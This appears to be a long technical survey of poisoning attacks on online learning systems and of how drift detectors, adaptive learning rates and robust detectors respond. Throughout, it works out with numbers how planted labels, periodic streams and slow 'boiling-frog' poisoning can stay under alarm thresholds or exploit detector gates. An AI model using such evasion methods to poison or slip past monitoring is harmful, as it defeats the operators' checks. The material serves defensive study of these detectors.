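| Winner | Old model | New model |
| Winner's true error | 10% | 32.5% |

The trial does force the attacker to plant more labels, because they have to keep planting them for all r batches. If they stop early, the frozen copy's recorded error falls back to 10% and the trial closes. But users may see the damage sooner, because the new model can start making predictions after one batch.

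If the attacker stops once the new model has replaced the original, the new model's errors show up against honest labels. DriftSurf then starts another trial, and a third model trained on those labels can replace the second. But DriftSurf has already discarded the original model and its training set, so the filter has to relearn unless somebody kept a copy for rollback.

A smaller attack can avoid the trial. Reversing all labels on a topic that makes up a share q of traffic raises the old model's recorded error by 80q percentage points. If q is below one eighth, the rise stays under 10 points and does not trigger an alarm. The old model then learns the wrong answers through its ordinary updates, which DriftSurf does not test. For the same reason, an old model that wins a trial may still have learned from false labels during the trial.

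Scoring both copies on a trusted set would show the attacked model's true error if the set's answers are up to date. Some researchers have instead built change detectors that resist poisoning, which could keep planted data from triggering a trial.

### Drift that a detector cannot see

DriftSurf also needs an alarm when a real change happens. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) showed in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* how to construct changing data that never triggers an alarm in detectors that compare the data in two windows. Their method exploits the choice of windows rather than the statistical test.

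Suppose each item at time t comes from distribution P with probability f(t), and otherwise from a different distribution Q. If f has the same average in both windows of every pair the detector compares, the two windows always contain the same mixture of P and Q, and no test on them can find the change. For two adjacent sliding windows of equal length, this happens whenever f repeats with a period equal to that length. For example, if each window holds 100 items and the stream alternates between 50 items from P and 50 from Q, every window contains 50 of each, so the detector misses the switch that occurs every 50 items.

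Hinder and colleagues tested this on streams of 1,000 items. In most runs on a periodic stream, the sliding-window detector's lowest p-value was between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high to raise an alarm. A detector that compared recent items with the entire earlier stream found the change in the same data with a p-value of 0.00.

Combining detectors helps because a stream must then go undetected by all of them, but it may not be enough if their windows are poorly chosen. For example, two sliding-window detectors with lengths of 100 and 150 would both miss a stream that repeats every 50 items.

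An attacker would need to control the mixture of incoming data very precisely to use this method, and in the experiments the attacker controlled the whole stream. But natural cycles can have the same effect, which is sometimes useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network where demand differs between weekdays and weekends. A detector with one-day windows reacted to the weekends, whereas one with one-week windows was unaffected by the weekly cycle and mainly detected the leak.

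### Models that adapt before the alarm

A change can also escape detection because the model learns it too quickly. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studied an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of ten decision trees that learn from each labelled item. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector and is replaced by a new tree when that detector finds a change. A separate monitor tracked the forest's errors to warn human operators.

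The monitor adds up unexpected errors. With e = 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, it updates its total by

S ← max(0, S + e − p₀ − c)

where p₀ is the normal error rate and c is a small tolerance. It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold λ. If the error rate jumps by 50 percentage points and c = 0.01, the total grows by 0.49 per item, so it needs about 51 items to reach λ = 25. If the forest recovers within 40 items, the total peaks near 20 and then falls.

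Minato and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. At λ = 25, the monitor detected none of the smallest changes, 92% of changes that raised the error by about 33 points, and 4% of changes that raised it by 50 points. The largest changes were harder to detect because the forest adapted to them faster. A threshold of 8 caught most changes above 15 points but produced too many false alarms once the data contained noise.

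Ordinary learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the extra error, so replacing trees contributed little to the recovery. In one setting where the monitor had missed all 100 changes, it still detected only 49 with every replacement blocked.

The effect is strongest for monitors that accumulate evidence over time. Out of 1,080 simulated shifts in market data, one such monitor detected 932 when monitoring a single non-adaptive tree and none when monitoring the adaptive forest. EDDM, a close relative of DDM, detected 882 with the tree and none with the forest. ADWIN, which compares averages instead, detected 1,063 shifts in the forest's errors.

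The accumulating monitor found 913 of the shifts when the forest had no internal detectors or tree replacement. However, after the largest simulated change, this forest's accuracy was about 24 points lower than the adaptive forest's. Minato and colleagues proposed having the monitor hold back the model's learning until an alarm sounds, but they did not test this. Their experiments covered mostly abrupt changes and only tree-based models, so neural networks may behave differently.

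DriftSurf's frozen copies address the same problem. Tahmasbi and colleagues chose them because a live model may slowly adapt to a drift and make it harder to detect, while a frozen copy keeps making the same errors. The copies also help with planted labels. If a model quickly learns false labels, its recorded error returns to normal, just as it would after real drift. A frozen copy's predictions still differ from the new labels, which gives an operator a chance to investigate whether the world has changed or someone has tampered with the feedback.

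## Forecasters that take larger steps when errors jump

DriftSurf responds to an apparent change by training a second model. A system can instead keep one model and update it in larger steps when the data seems to have changed. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for forecasting. The usual sign of change is a jump in the model's errors, which planted data can also cause.

### Why the best step size grows with drift

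In *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023) worked out how large each step should be when the best parameters keep changing. They judged a learner by its *regret*, its total loss minus that of an ideal model that always has the best current parameters.

Their most precise result is for linear regression, which predicts a value from a weighted sum of d inputs. Suppose each update uses B examples, the labels have noise variance σ², and v is the estimated squared distance between the model's weights and the best current weights. The best step size, up to a maximum that the user sets, is

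η = vB / ((d + 1)v + σ²d)

With one input, one example per update and σ = 1, the step is 0.01 at v = 0.01 and 0.33 at v = 1. The step should be smaller when the model is close to the target, because most of the remaining error is then noise and the model has less to gain from each example.

The algorithm updates v after every step. Learning lowers v, label noise raises it slightly, and a move of length γ in the best weights adds about 2γ√v. A sudden shift therefore increases the step size, which falls again as the model catches up. If nothing changes, the step size eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The researchers also derived formulas for wider classes of loss functions, where a larger shift also calls for a larger step.

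In one experiment, a small neural network learned to classify pancreas cells while the mix of cell types changed three times. The network used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its own step sizes. An initial learning rate of 0.01 gave the lowest regret, while a rate of 0.1 made the model's errors grow out of control. Resetting Adam at every shift, which raises the step size, lowered the regret further.

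The researchers knew when each of these shifts came. In deployment, γ is unknown, so Fahrbach and colleagues suggested estimating it from how far the model's parameters have moved in recent updates. If planted feedback also moves the parameters far enough, the estimated drift and the step size both rise, and the next planted item has a larger effect.

The proofs do not show that larger steps are safe when the feedback may be false. The theory allows an adversary to choose how the data change, but the adversary's choices also change which parameters are best, so the model should follow the data. When an attacker plants false feedback, the best parameters stay the same, and a model that follows the data moves away from them.

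### Checking whether recent errors agree

Miyaguchi and Kajino (2019), in *Cogra*, estimated the best step size from the gradients, which give the direction and size of the correction that each item calls for. Cogra builds on an earlier method called vSGD, and both use the formula

η = g² / (h·q)

where g is the average gradient, q is the average squared gradient, and h is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameter moves. For the one-parameter estimate of a mean, h = 1 and each gradient is just the error. If the estimate is a distance D from the true mean and the noise has variance σ², the formula becomes D²/(D² + σ²). With σ = 1, the step is 0.01 at D = 0.1 and 0.9 at D = 3.

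Random errors point in both directions, so they raise q but largely cancel out in g. After drift, most errors point the same way and raise both q and g. The step size therefore depends on whether recent errors share a direction, which limits the effect of a single outlier.

Suppose the averages cover the last 20 items, honest noise has σ = 1, and the estimate still equals the true mean. One planted value 20 units too high gives an average error of 1 and an average squared error of 21, so the step is 0.05. Five such values give averages of 5 and 101, and a step of 0.25. If all 20 values are planted, the step is almost 1, and the estimate moves almost all the way to the attacker's value. The formula protects well against scattered errors, but the step is largest when an attacker keeps sending the same false value.

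Cogra and vSGD differ in how they compute the averages. After a long stable period, vSGD's averages respond slowly to a change. Cogra weighs the old average against each new gradient according to their estimated errors, so the old average loses weight after a change. In one simulation, a mean stayed stable for 10,000 steps, then moved from −1 to 1 over the next 100. vSGD's estimate of the average gradient was still wrong hundreds of steps after the move, while Cogra's recovered quickly.

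Miyaguchi and Kajino also tested Cogra on five real series from three people's motion sensors, an EEG recording and a set of gas sensors. Its total loss was 16% to 67% lower than vSGD's. However, even without an attacker, a version of Cogra that automatically set a single step size for all parameters had more than three million times vSGD's loss. The curvature differed greatly between two groups of parameters, by a factor of over a million on the motion data, so no single step size suited both.

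These tests covered only linear forecasting models. In *Optimizing the Learning Rate for the Online Training of Neural Networks*, Cazzonelli, Kulbach and Thoma (2025) tested common learning-rate schedules, and ways of adapting them to drift, on neural networks that learn from streams. They also proposed a way to tune the rate before the stream begins and found it more effective than conventional tuning. Tuning in advance still matters for many change-aware rules, because they multiply a base rate that the user sets beforehand.

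### Scaling the step by the latest error

One such rule is the Adaptive Incremental Gating System, which He, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *AIGS*, published in October. AIGS compresses sensor readings into a few numbers and passes them to a small neural network that makes the forecasts. Its error L is the squared difference between a reading and the system's reconstruction of it from the compressed form. For each reading, AIGS computes

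A ← 0.95A + 0.05L

r = L / A

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − τ)))

η = η₀(1 + M·w)

Here A is a running average of the error, so r compares the latest error with recent ones. The third line is a sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes ½ when r equals the threshold τ. Its output w then scales up the base step η₀ by a factor of at most 1 + M.

For example, with η₀ = 0.01, M = 9 and τ = 3, the step is 0.021 when the latest error equals the average (r = 1). If the error jumps to ten times its usual level, r rises to 6.9 rather than 10, because the jump also raises the average a little. The step is then 0.098, close to the maximum of 0.1. Because L is a squared error, a reading only about three times as far as usual from its reconstruction is enough to cause this jump.

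One planted outlier has the same effect, and it also slows the recovery. Suppose the rule sets the step for the one-parameter estimate of a mean, with a usual squared error of 1. A planted value 20 units too high has a squared error of 400, so it gets a step of 0.1 and moves the estimate by 2 units, compared with 0.4 at the ordinary step. The outlier also raises the running average of squared errors to about 21. Errors on the genuine values that follow are small by comparison and get steps of only about 0.015, so the estimate returns to the true mean more slowly than it would at the ordinary step.

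After a real change, the steps are larger only briefly. If the squared error stays at ten times its old level, the average rises to match it, and the step falls to 0.05 by the sixth item and 0.04 by the tenth. The rule therefore takes its largest steps on the first few surprising items, when it is hardest to tell a real change from an outlier.

He and colleagues used milder settings, with M = 1 and τ = 0.5 for most datasets. An ordinary error then gives a step 1.6 times the base step, and no error can more than double the base step. Even an enormous outlier therefore raises the step less than a quarter above its size for an ordinary error. For noisy weather data they used M = 5 and τ = 1, which lets an outlier raise the step by about 70%. Larger values of M made the system follow random fluctuations and increased its forecast errors.

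On one road-traffic dataset, the network recovered from error spikes in about 13 steps with AIGS and 20 without it when forecasting three to six steps ahead. However, its typical forecast error was slightly larger with AIGS, at 30.6 against 27.5. For forecasts 12 to 24 steps ahead, AIGS cut the recovery time from 30 steps to 17 and the typical error from 52.4 to 34.4. He and colleagues did not test planted readings. They recommended that people check the system's warnings before acting on them, because some were false alarms.

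### A Kalman filter with an alarm

AIGS reacts to single errors, but a statistical test could hold back the faster learning until there is stronger evidence of change. In an August preprint, *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested such a system with three large forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5. The models stayed fixed while a small linear adapter learned online to correct their forecasts for the next 96 steps.

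A Kalman filter updated the adapter. Such a filter keeps a *covariance*, a record of how uncertain its parameter estimates are, and takes larger steps when they are more uncertain. With one parameter, let P be the uncertainty after the last update, Q the amount that the filter adds at every step because the right answer may have moved, and R the variance of the noise in the feedback. The step size is

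K = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)

and the update then reduces the uncertainty to (1 − K)(P + Q). With R = 1, the step size settles at about 0.10 if Q = 0.01 and at 0.27 if Q = 0.1. Han and Qu's filter adjusted Q and R as it ran, so its step size was already change-aware. They added a gate with three parts, which were an alarm, a drift response and a cap on large errors.

To decide when to sound the alarm, the gate scales each forecast error by the spread that the filter expected and compares it with up to 250 recent ones. This gives a p-value, roughly the share of recent errors that were at least as large. The gate then multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

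ε·p^(ε − 1)

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. The gate averages 19 such totals, each with a different ε from 0.05 to 0.95, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 20. If the average starts at 1, two p-values of 0.01 in a row would raise it to about 27. The total restarts after an alarm.

Statisticians call this total a *conformal test martingale*. Its false-alarm guarantee requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Each multiplication then leaves the total unchanged on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the test runs. This exact guarantee has been proven for the standard form of the test, but not for Han and Qu's version, which uses only recent errors.

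After an alarm, the gate multiplies Q by 10 and lets this increase fade over 50 steps. It also partly resets the covariance, so new feedback can move the parameters further, and changes the filter's *forgetting factor*, which controls how quickly old data lose influence.

The cap handles isolated spikes. If an error is larger than 99.9% of those that the filter's assumptions predict, the gate limits its influence or skips the update. The gate does not check for spikes during the 50 steps after an alarm, presumably so that large errors from a real change can fully influence the updates.

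### Alarms on every series

Han and Qu used two datasets of electricity transformer readings (ETTh2 and ETTm1) and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. The test periods lasted between 12,922 and 52,117 steps. For every combination of dataset and forecasting model, they ran three versions with three random seeds each: the full gate, the cap without the drift response, and the same gate with ordinary gradient descent instead of a Kalman filter.

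The alarm sounded in all 135 runs without planted data, between 18 and 1,340 times per run. Under the textbook guarantee, it should have sounded in at most about seven runs on average. However, the runs are not independent, because the seeds reused the same 15 combinations of series and forecasts.

Some alarms may have been correct, because the real series could contain drift. Han and Qu therefore ran two further tests. First, they fed the alarm artificial error scores that met its assumption, and it sounded in 1 of 60 runs. They then ran the complete system on artificial series with a smooth pattern, random noise and no drift. The alarm sounded in all 60 runs, 33 to 42 times in each.

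The alarm therefore worked on suitable data, but the errors of a learning filter were unsuitable because every correction to the filter affects its next error, so successive errors are related. The feedback also contributed to this, because after each step the filter received the right answers for the whole 96-step forecast, and 95 of those 96 values reappeared in the next set. Han and Qu did not determine which part of the loop caused most of the alarms.

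Replacing the alarm with either of two detectors designed to control how often false alarms occur did not help. Both also went off in all 135 runs, even with thresholds as high as 100,000.

### How the drift response made the filter diverge

False alarms would have done little harm if the response had been mild. Without the gate, the filter never diverged in 45 earlier runs. Its one weakness was a brief burst of very large errors in the weather data, the worst at step 18,536. Han and Qu designed the gate partly to fix this burst, but the gate made it worse.

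While errors were raised before step 18,536, the alarm went off every five to ten steps. Since each boost to Q took 50 steps to fade, the multiplier never fell below 8. The repeated alarms also kept the search for spikes switched off, so the gate treated the worst error as a normal update.

With TimesFM 2.5, the squared error at that step was about 12 times as large as without the gate, and the average error over the whole run rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With TiRex and Chronos-2, the filter diverged at that step in all six runs on the original data. It also diverged in all 54 weather runs in which Han and Qu added false labels.

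They then tested each part of the response separately:

| Response to an alarm | Runs that diverged with TiRex and Chronos-2 | Average error with TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 | 0.36 |
| Tenfold boost to Q only | 0 of 6 | 0.38 |
| New forgetting factor only | Not reported separately | 0.34 |
| Covariance reset only | 6 of 6 | 2.50–3.03 |
| All three | 6 of 6 | 2.57–3.06 |

Resetting the covariance was enough to cause the divergence, but the temporary boost never did. The one-parameter formula may explain why a reset is riskier. In the earlier example, a tenfold boost raises the settled step size from 0.10 to 0.27, but a reset that raised P to 10 would give a step of 0.91, so the filter would discard almost everything it had learned and follow the next item.

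The timing of the feedback also mattered. When Han and Qu delayed the feedback by 96 steps, to match the wait a real forecaster would face, none of the nine runs with the full gate diverged. The gate still increased the average error of all three forecasting models, by 40% to 140%.

The full gate also recovered more slowly than the filter alone after sudden changes, which the drift response was meant to handle. On artificial series with such changes, it took about 140 steps on average to recover, compared with 117 for the filter, and its final error was about four times as large. A mistake in the settings may be one reason. The forgetting factor rose from 0.90 to 0.95 after an alarm, so the response slowed forgetting when it was supposed to speed up learning.

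### What the cap could and could not stop

To test the cap, Han and Qu changed 5% of the labels the filter learned from, but scored its forecasts against the correct labels. Each false label was an isolated spike in a random direction, six times the normal spread of the data. The table shows the relative rise in error, so 1 means the error doubled.

| Dataset | Filter alone | Cap without drift response | Full gate |
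|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Traffic | 3.73 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| ETTm1 | 2.68 | 0.63 | 6.28 |
| Electricity | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.31 |
| Weather | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

The cap greatly reduced the damage on the three datasets where spikes had done much harm. Adding the drift response made the result worse on all three, and on ETTm1 the full gate did worse than no protection at all. The weather averages leave out the runs that diverged, which were one of nine with the cap and six of nine with the full gate.

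Even without the alarm, a simpler version of the cap with a fixed cutoff and fixed filter settings kept the rise in error to 0.05 or less on every dataset. On the original weather data, however, this version's average error was well below the unprotected filter's with TiRex and Chronos-2, but 9.5 times as high with TimesFM 2.5.

Every version failed when the false labels were sustained. Han and Qu shifted all labels in one continuous block by three times the normal spread, again for 5% of the steps. On ETTh2 and ETTm1, the relative rise in error was between 7.8 and 19.3 for every method, and the versions with a gate were often the worst. On the traffic data, it was between 9.5 and 18.3 for every version of the Kalman filter.

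Even in the shortest test period, such a block lasts about 650 steps, so the filter has hundreds of updates to learn the false level. The 250 errors that the alarm uses for comparison can also all come from inside the block. Learning the new level would have been correct if the level had really changed.

These results come from a preprint about one configuration of one system, so another filter or response might work better. The false labels were also random, whereas an attacker could choose their timing. For example, two moderately unusual values might set off the alarm, which would turn off spike detection for 50 steps and make the filter more responsive. A much larger planted value could then do far more damage than it would alone. Han and Qu did not test such a sequence.

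### Waiting for surprise to accumulate

Instead of taking larger steps after surprising errors, a model can wait until enough surprise has built up before it learns at all. Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, a July preprint, applied this idea to a small adapter on top of a fixed forecasting model. For each item, Black-Mamba converts the forecast error into a surprise score s and updates a total:

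u ← λu + s

The factor λ is below 1, so older surprise counts for less. If u reaches a threshold τ, the system takes one gradient step on the adapter and reduces u or resets it to zero. Otherwise the adapter does not change.

Suppose λ = 0.9, τ = 5 and u returns to zero after every update. A single surprise of 4 causes no update, and its contribution to u decays to 1.4 after ten more items. A surprise of 1 on every item triggers an update at the seventh item. A steady surprise s below 0.5 never triggers an update, because u levels off at s/(1 − λ) = 10s, which is below 5.

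Soriano and colleagues proved a limit on needless updates. If there is no drift and the surprise scores are random noise between −b and b with an average of zero, the chance that the total is above the threshold at any given time is at most

exp(−τ²(1 − λ²) / (2b²))

With b = 1 and λ = 0.9, the limit is 9% at τ = 5 and 0.2% at τ = 8. The limit assumes that the surprise in the feedback averages out to zero, and an attacker can choose feedback that breaks this assumption.

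On seven artificial streams with drift, Black-Mamba made 52% as many updates as an adapter that learned from every item, and achieved 98.9% of that adapter's improvement over a fixed model. It updated more often where errors were larger.

The evidence from real data is weaker. On most of the eight real datasets, a fixed model, a constantly updated one and Black-Mamba had the same error to three decimal places. The exception was exchange rates, where Black-Mamba updated on 7.5% to 10.4% of the steps. For forecasts 720 steps ahead, the constantly updated model's squared error was 1.8% higher than Black-Mamba's, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Black-Mamba's average error over all forecast lengths matched the fixed model's, so its benefit there was avoiding harmful updates.

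Soriano and colleagues tested noisy streams but reported no test with planted feedback. Their rule should stop a lone outlier whose surprise is below the threshold. An attacker can get around this by repeating a smaller outlier, since steady surprise builds up the same way whether it comes from drift or an attack.

Suppose every eighth item is planted and has a surprise of 3, while the honest items have none because the model already predicts them well. With the same settings, the total reaches 5.1 at the fourth planted item and triggers an update. Over 32 items, the attacker gets one update instead of the four that a constantly learning model would have made from the planted items, so the attack proceeds at a quarter of the speed.

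But the surprise of earlier items only determines *when* the adapter learns. The gradient step uses the latest item, which in this example is always planted. A constantly learning model would also have taken 28 steps on honest items, which could have corrected the effect of the planted feedback right away. Black-Mamba doesn't learn from the honest items until they become surprising enough to trigger updates of their own.

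A higher threshold would stop this attacker, because the total would level off at about 5.3. But the model would also stop learning from any real change that produced the same amount of surprise. The attacker could respond by planting items more often or making them more surprising.

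## How a poisoning attack differs from natural drift

Change detectors and change-aware step sizes respond to surprising feedback without determining its cause. A system that could recognise poisoning could ignore the planted data and still adapt to natural drift. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) set out to build a change detector that does this in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*.

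### Planted items and planted concepts

*Adversarial drift* is poisoning that looks like a change in the data and so prompts the model to adapt to it. Korycki and Krawczyk use the term more broadly, for any poisoning that interferes with adaptation, and describe two kinds.

In an *instance-based* attack, the attacker plants individual corrupted examples, such as ones with false labels. If these examples match the old state of the world, they slow the model's adaptation to a real change. They can also add noise that the model learns as if it were a pattern.

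In a *concept-based* attack, the planted items are consistent with each other and together look like a new state of the world, so the model may adapt to a change that never happened. An attacker can also plant consistent items that match the old state, which hides a real change and keeps the model from adapting. Outlier tests are unlikely to catch such items, because each one resembles many others.

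### A detector that learns what the data look like

The detector is based on a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a small neural network that learns which values tend to occur together. One layer of units holds an item's features, another holds its label, and a hidden layer between them captures patterns that link the two. The machine is "restricted" because connections run only between layers, never within one. It assigns an energy to every combination of features v, hidden values h and label z:

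E = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ cₖzₖ − Σ wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ − Σ uⱼₖhⱼzₖ

Here a, b, c, w and u are parameters that the machine learns. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), so training lowers the energy of combinations that occur often. The detector then works in three steps:

1. It passes each new item through the hidden layer and tries to reconstruct the item's features and label. The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and the reconstruction.
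2. It averages this error over a batch of 25 to 100 items and fits a straight line to the recent averages to find their trend.
3. It uses a statistical test, called a Granger causality test, to check whether the trend at one batch helps to predict the trend at the next. If it does not, the detector raises an alarm.

Poisoned data could corrupt the machine itself, so Korycki and Krawczyk added two protections. The first is a training rule that reduces the influence of items far from the rest of their batch, a gradual form of clipping. The second is a gate on each feature. The machine learns from the feature's value when the gate is open, and otherwise assigns the value to a separate model of corrupted data, a normal distribution with its own mean and variance.

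### Results against standard detectors

Korycki and Krawczyk used 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million items. Six were artificial and six were real, including network intrusions, traffic from hijacked household devices and particle-physics measurements. For the instance-based attack, they changed 5% to 25% of the labels to another class at random. For the concept-based attack, they inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial items, which made up at most 2.5% of the shortest streams and 0.3% of the longest.

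They compared their detector with five others, including the one by Ross and colleagues. All six worked with the same kind of decision tree, which adapted when an alarm sounded. To summarise the damage, the researchers proposed a measure called *relative loss of robustness*. If M₀ is the accuracy on clean data and M_l is the accuracy at poisoning level l, the loss at that level is

RLR_l = (M₀ − M_l) / M₀

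A fall from 90% to 72%, for example, is a loss of 0.2. For L levels with weights ω_l that add up to 1, the overall measure is

RLR = (1/L) · Σ ω_l · RLR_l

The published scores do not match the formula. The weights already average the losses, and the formula then divides by L again, so with five levels the result cannot exceed 0.2. Yet the paper reports scores of up to 0.95 and treats higher ones as better. The scores may show the share of accuracy that remained, but the paper does not say so. They are therefore useful for ranking the detectors but hard to interpret as amounts of damage.

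The table averages the scores over the 12 streams. EDDM was the weakest of the standard detectors on average, and WSTD, which compares recent errors with older ones, was the strongest.

| Planted data | Labels available | EDDM | WSTD | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random false labels | All | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Random false labels | 5–30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Blocks of artificial items | All | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
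| Blocks of artificial items | 5–30% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The robust detector scored highest on every stream in all four settings. The gates helped most against planted blocks. The average score against these blocks, over the full and partial sets of labels, was 0.35 with neither protection, 0.48 with the training rule alone, 0.60 with the gates alone and 0.70 with both. The training rule helped more than the gates against random false labels.

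Korycki and Krawczyk reported that, with enough planted blocks, every standard detector did worse than random guessing. This implies that the damage lasted much longer than the attacks. In a stream of a million items, 100 blocks are about 10,000 items apart. Even if a two-class classifier that is normally right 90% of the time got everything wrong after each block, the failure would have to last about 4,400 items to bring overall accuracy down to 50%. The paper gives no recovery times that would explain such lasting damage.

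The instance-based test also says little about deliberate attacks, because random false labels are only label noise.

### Signs of an attack

Suppose a code editor's users stop accepting one suggested function name and start accepting another. The library's developers may have renamed the function, or an attacker may want the editor to suggest a function from a malicious package. An operator who suspects poisoning can look for the ways attacks usually differ from natural drift.

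One sign of poisoning is that the change benefits somebody and affects only a few inputs. This sign is most useful when the operator can guess what an attacker would want, such as more suggestions for one unknown package. A careful attacker can disguise the attack by planting harmless changes on other topics, or wait for a real change and hide the false feedback among honest reports of it.

Attacks also tend to come from fewer sources than natural drift does. A renamed function affects every programmer who uses the library, while planted feedback may come from a few dozen new accounts. Counting sources works well if accounts are hard to obtain, but attackers can buy them, as Bursztein found with Gmail. Counting can also mislead when a real change affects only a small group, such as the users of a rare library.

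A real change usually leaves traces outside the feedback. If developers renamed a function, their release notes should mention it and code that uses the new name should run. These traces are hard to fake because an attacker would have to tamper with a second system. However, the attacker can target something no other system measures, such as which of two correct answers users prefer. Two measurements that depend on the same users are also not independent checks.

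Finally, an attacker who pays for accounts has a reason to stop once the model has changed. If the feedback returns to its old pattern soon after an update, the shift was probably not lasting drift. Korycki and Krawczyk similarly expected attacks to come and go, and real drift to become increasingly visible as the stream continues. But this reversal appears only after the model has learned the false pattern, and seasonal changes also reverse. The attacker can avoid a clear reversal by continuing at a low rate or stopping gradually.

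### Drift that reacts to the model

Attackers may also change their behaviour whenever the model is updated. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) studies this in attackers who disguise malicious inputs to evade a classifier. They send test inputs, observe which ones the classifier accepts, and build their attacks from those, without planting false feedback. When the defender retrains the classifier, the attackers start again.

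Sethi and Kantardzic tried to limit what these tests reveal. Suppose legitimate items have two features equal to 1, and malicious items have both equal to 0. If the classifier uses both features, an attacker can discover that both matter and send (1, 1), which looks exactly like a legitimate item. If it uses only the first, it accepts (1, 0) as well as (1, 1), so testing cannot reveal that the second feature is also 1 in legitimate items.

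Their system therefore trains two classifiers on separate halves of the features. Users see only the first classifier's answers, and the system tracks how often the hidden second one disagrees with it. An attack that imitates legitimate items on the first half of the features often fails to imitate them on the second. If disagreement moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, the system asks experts to label the next batch of items. It retrains both classifiers only if those labels show that accuracy has fallen.

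The researchers simulated attacks on four datasets. When each dataset was attacked once, a detector that watched for uncertain predictions missed the attack on all four, because the attackers had discarded any input that might look uncertain. The hidden classifier detected the attack every time and needed expert labels for only 2.5% to 5% of the items. The table shows accuracy on the phishing-website data.

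| Method | One attack | Five attacks in succession |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69% | 51% |
| Watching for uncertain predictions | 69% | 62% |
| Hidden classifier | 90–91% | 93–95% |
| Expert labels for every item | 94% | 96% |

The legitimate data never drifted in these simulations, so the results show that the system can detect an attack, but not that it can tell an attack from natural drift, which could also make the two classifiers disagree. This matters less when the labels come from experts, because retraining on correct labels is a reasonable response to either cause. But the operator needs to know the cause when the only new labels come from the suspect feedback.

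When feedback may be planted, operators can similarly delay an update for a random group of users. If feedback changes only in groups that have received the update, the change is a reaction to the model rather than to events in the world. That doesn't prove an attack, since honest users also react to new suggestions. An attacker can defeat the comparison by sending the same planted feedback to every version, but then can't adjust the attack after each update.

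An attacker who learns every feature of the legitimate data can imitate it perfectly, and then even the hidden classifier cannot distinguish the imitation from the real data.

### When the two streams look the same

A careful attacker can weaken each of these signs. If an attacker can produce exactly the feedback stream that a real change would produce, any rule that reads only this stream gets the same input in both cases and must respond in the same way. A rule that adapts to 95% of real changes will therefore also adapt to 95% of these attacks. A larger neural network or a longer stream does not help as long as the imitation stays perfect.

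A nearly perfect imitation leaves only a little room for improvement. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that a real change and an attack give to any set of possible streams. Statisticians call this the *total variation distance*. For every rule,

P(adapt | real change) − P(adapt | attack) ≤ D

If D = 0.1, a rule that adapts to 95% of real changes must also adapt to at least 85% of the attacks.

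When an attack and natural drift produce identical feedback streams, the operator can still consider how common attacks are. If one in 100 such streams comes from an attacker, it may be sensible to adapt every time and accept the occasional mistake. The operator has to get that estimate from another source, because reading a stream doesn't change the chance that it came from an attacker.

The argument applies only to attackers who can convincingly imitate natural drift. Suppose a library has 10,000 regular users and an attacker controls 200 accounts. The attacker cannot make most users appear to switch to a new function name, so a rule that requires a majority would stop this attack and still follow a widely adopted change. But if the operator cannot tell the attacker's accounts from those of real users, the same 200 accounts could perfectly imitate a change among the 200 users of a rare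 library. Lowering the threshold enough to follow such small changes would also let the attack through.

Evidence from outside the feedback can quickly distinguish drift from an attack. Suppose the new answer is right for 90% of the affected inputs after a real change, but for only 10% during an attack. If an expert checks five recent affected inputs chosen at random and the operator follows the majority, the chance of a wrong decision is under 1% in either case. The expert has to judge these inputs by current facts, because older labels may be out of date.

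### What the robust detector relies on

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector reads only the stream, so the same limit applies to it. It must have succeeded because the planted data in their experiments differed from the real changes.

Several differences could have helped the detector. The random false labels had no consistent pattern. The planted blocks were only 250 items long, in streams of at least a million, whereas a real change can last for hundreds of thousands of items. The researchers also made the blocks with software for generating artificial streams, so the planted items may have looked quite unlike the genuine ones in the six real streams. The planted data did not respond to the detector's behaviour in either attack.

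The test would have been harder if the researchers had planted all 25,000 items in one long block, or copied the start of a real change from later in the stream. The gates might then have blocked genuine new data along with the planted items, or let both through. Han and Qu's cap on large errors did fail in a similar case, when the false labels came in one long block.

The study also measured only the decision tree's accuracy. It did not report how often each detector raised an alarm for a real change or for a planted one. The higher accuracy suggests that the detector handled these attacks well, but does not show that it can recognise poisoning in general.

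### Slow poisoning

An attacker can also imitate the gradual change that a system accepts without raising an alarm. In *slow poisoning*, each planted change stays within normal variation, and the model adapts to it before the next one arrives. The idea comes from research on network anomaly detection, where it is known as a boiling-frog attack. A detector learns what normal traffic looks like from recent traffic. Before flooding the network, an attacker sends a little extra traffic and increases it step by step, so that the detector learns to treat high traffic as normal.

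Suppose traffic averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 5. A detector raises an alarm if a measurement is more than 15 units above the average. It recalculates the average from the latest week's traffic. A sudden flood of 60 extra units is 12 standard deviations above normal, so the detector would catch it at once.

Now suppose the attacker adds 2.5 units in the first week, 5 in the second, and so on. Each week's traffic is only about 2.5 units above the previous week's average. The chance that any one measurement causes an alarm rises from about 0.1% to 0.6%, which the operator could easily overlook. After 24 weeks, the extra traffic has reached 60 units and the detector's average is 160.

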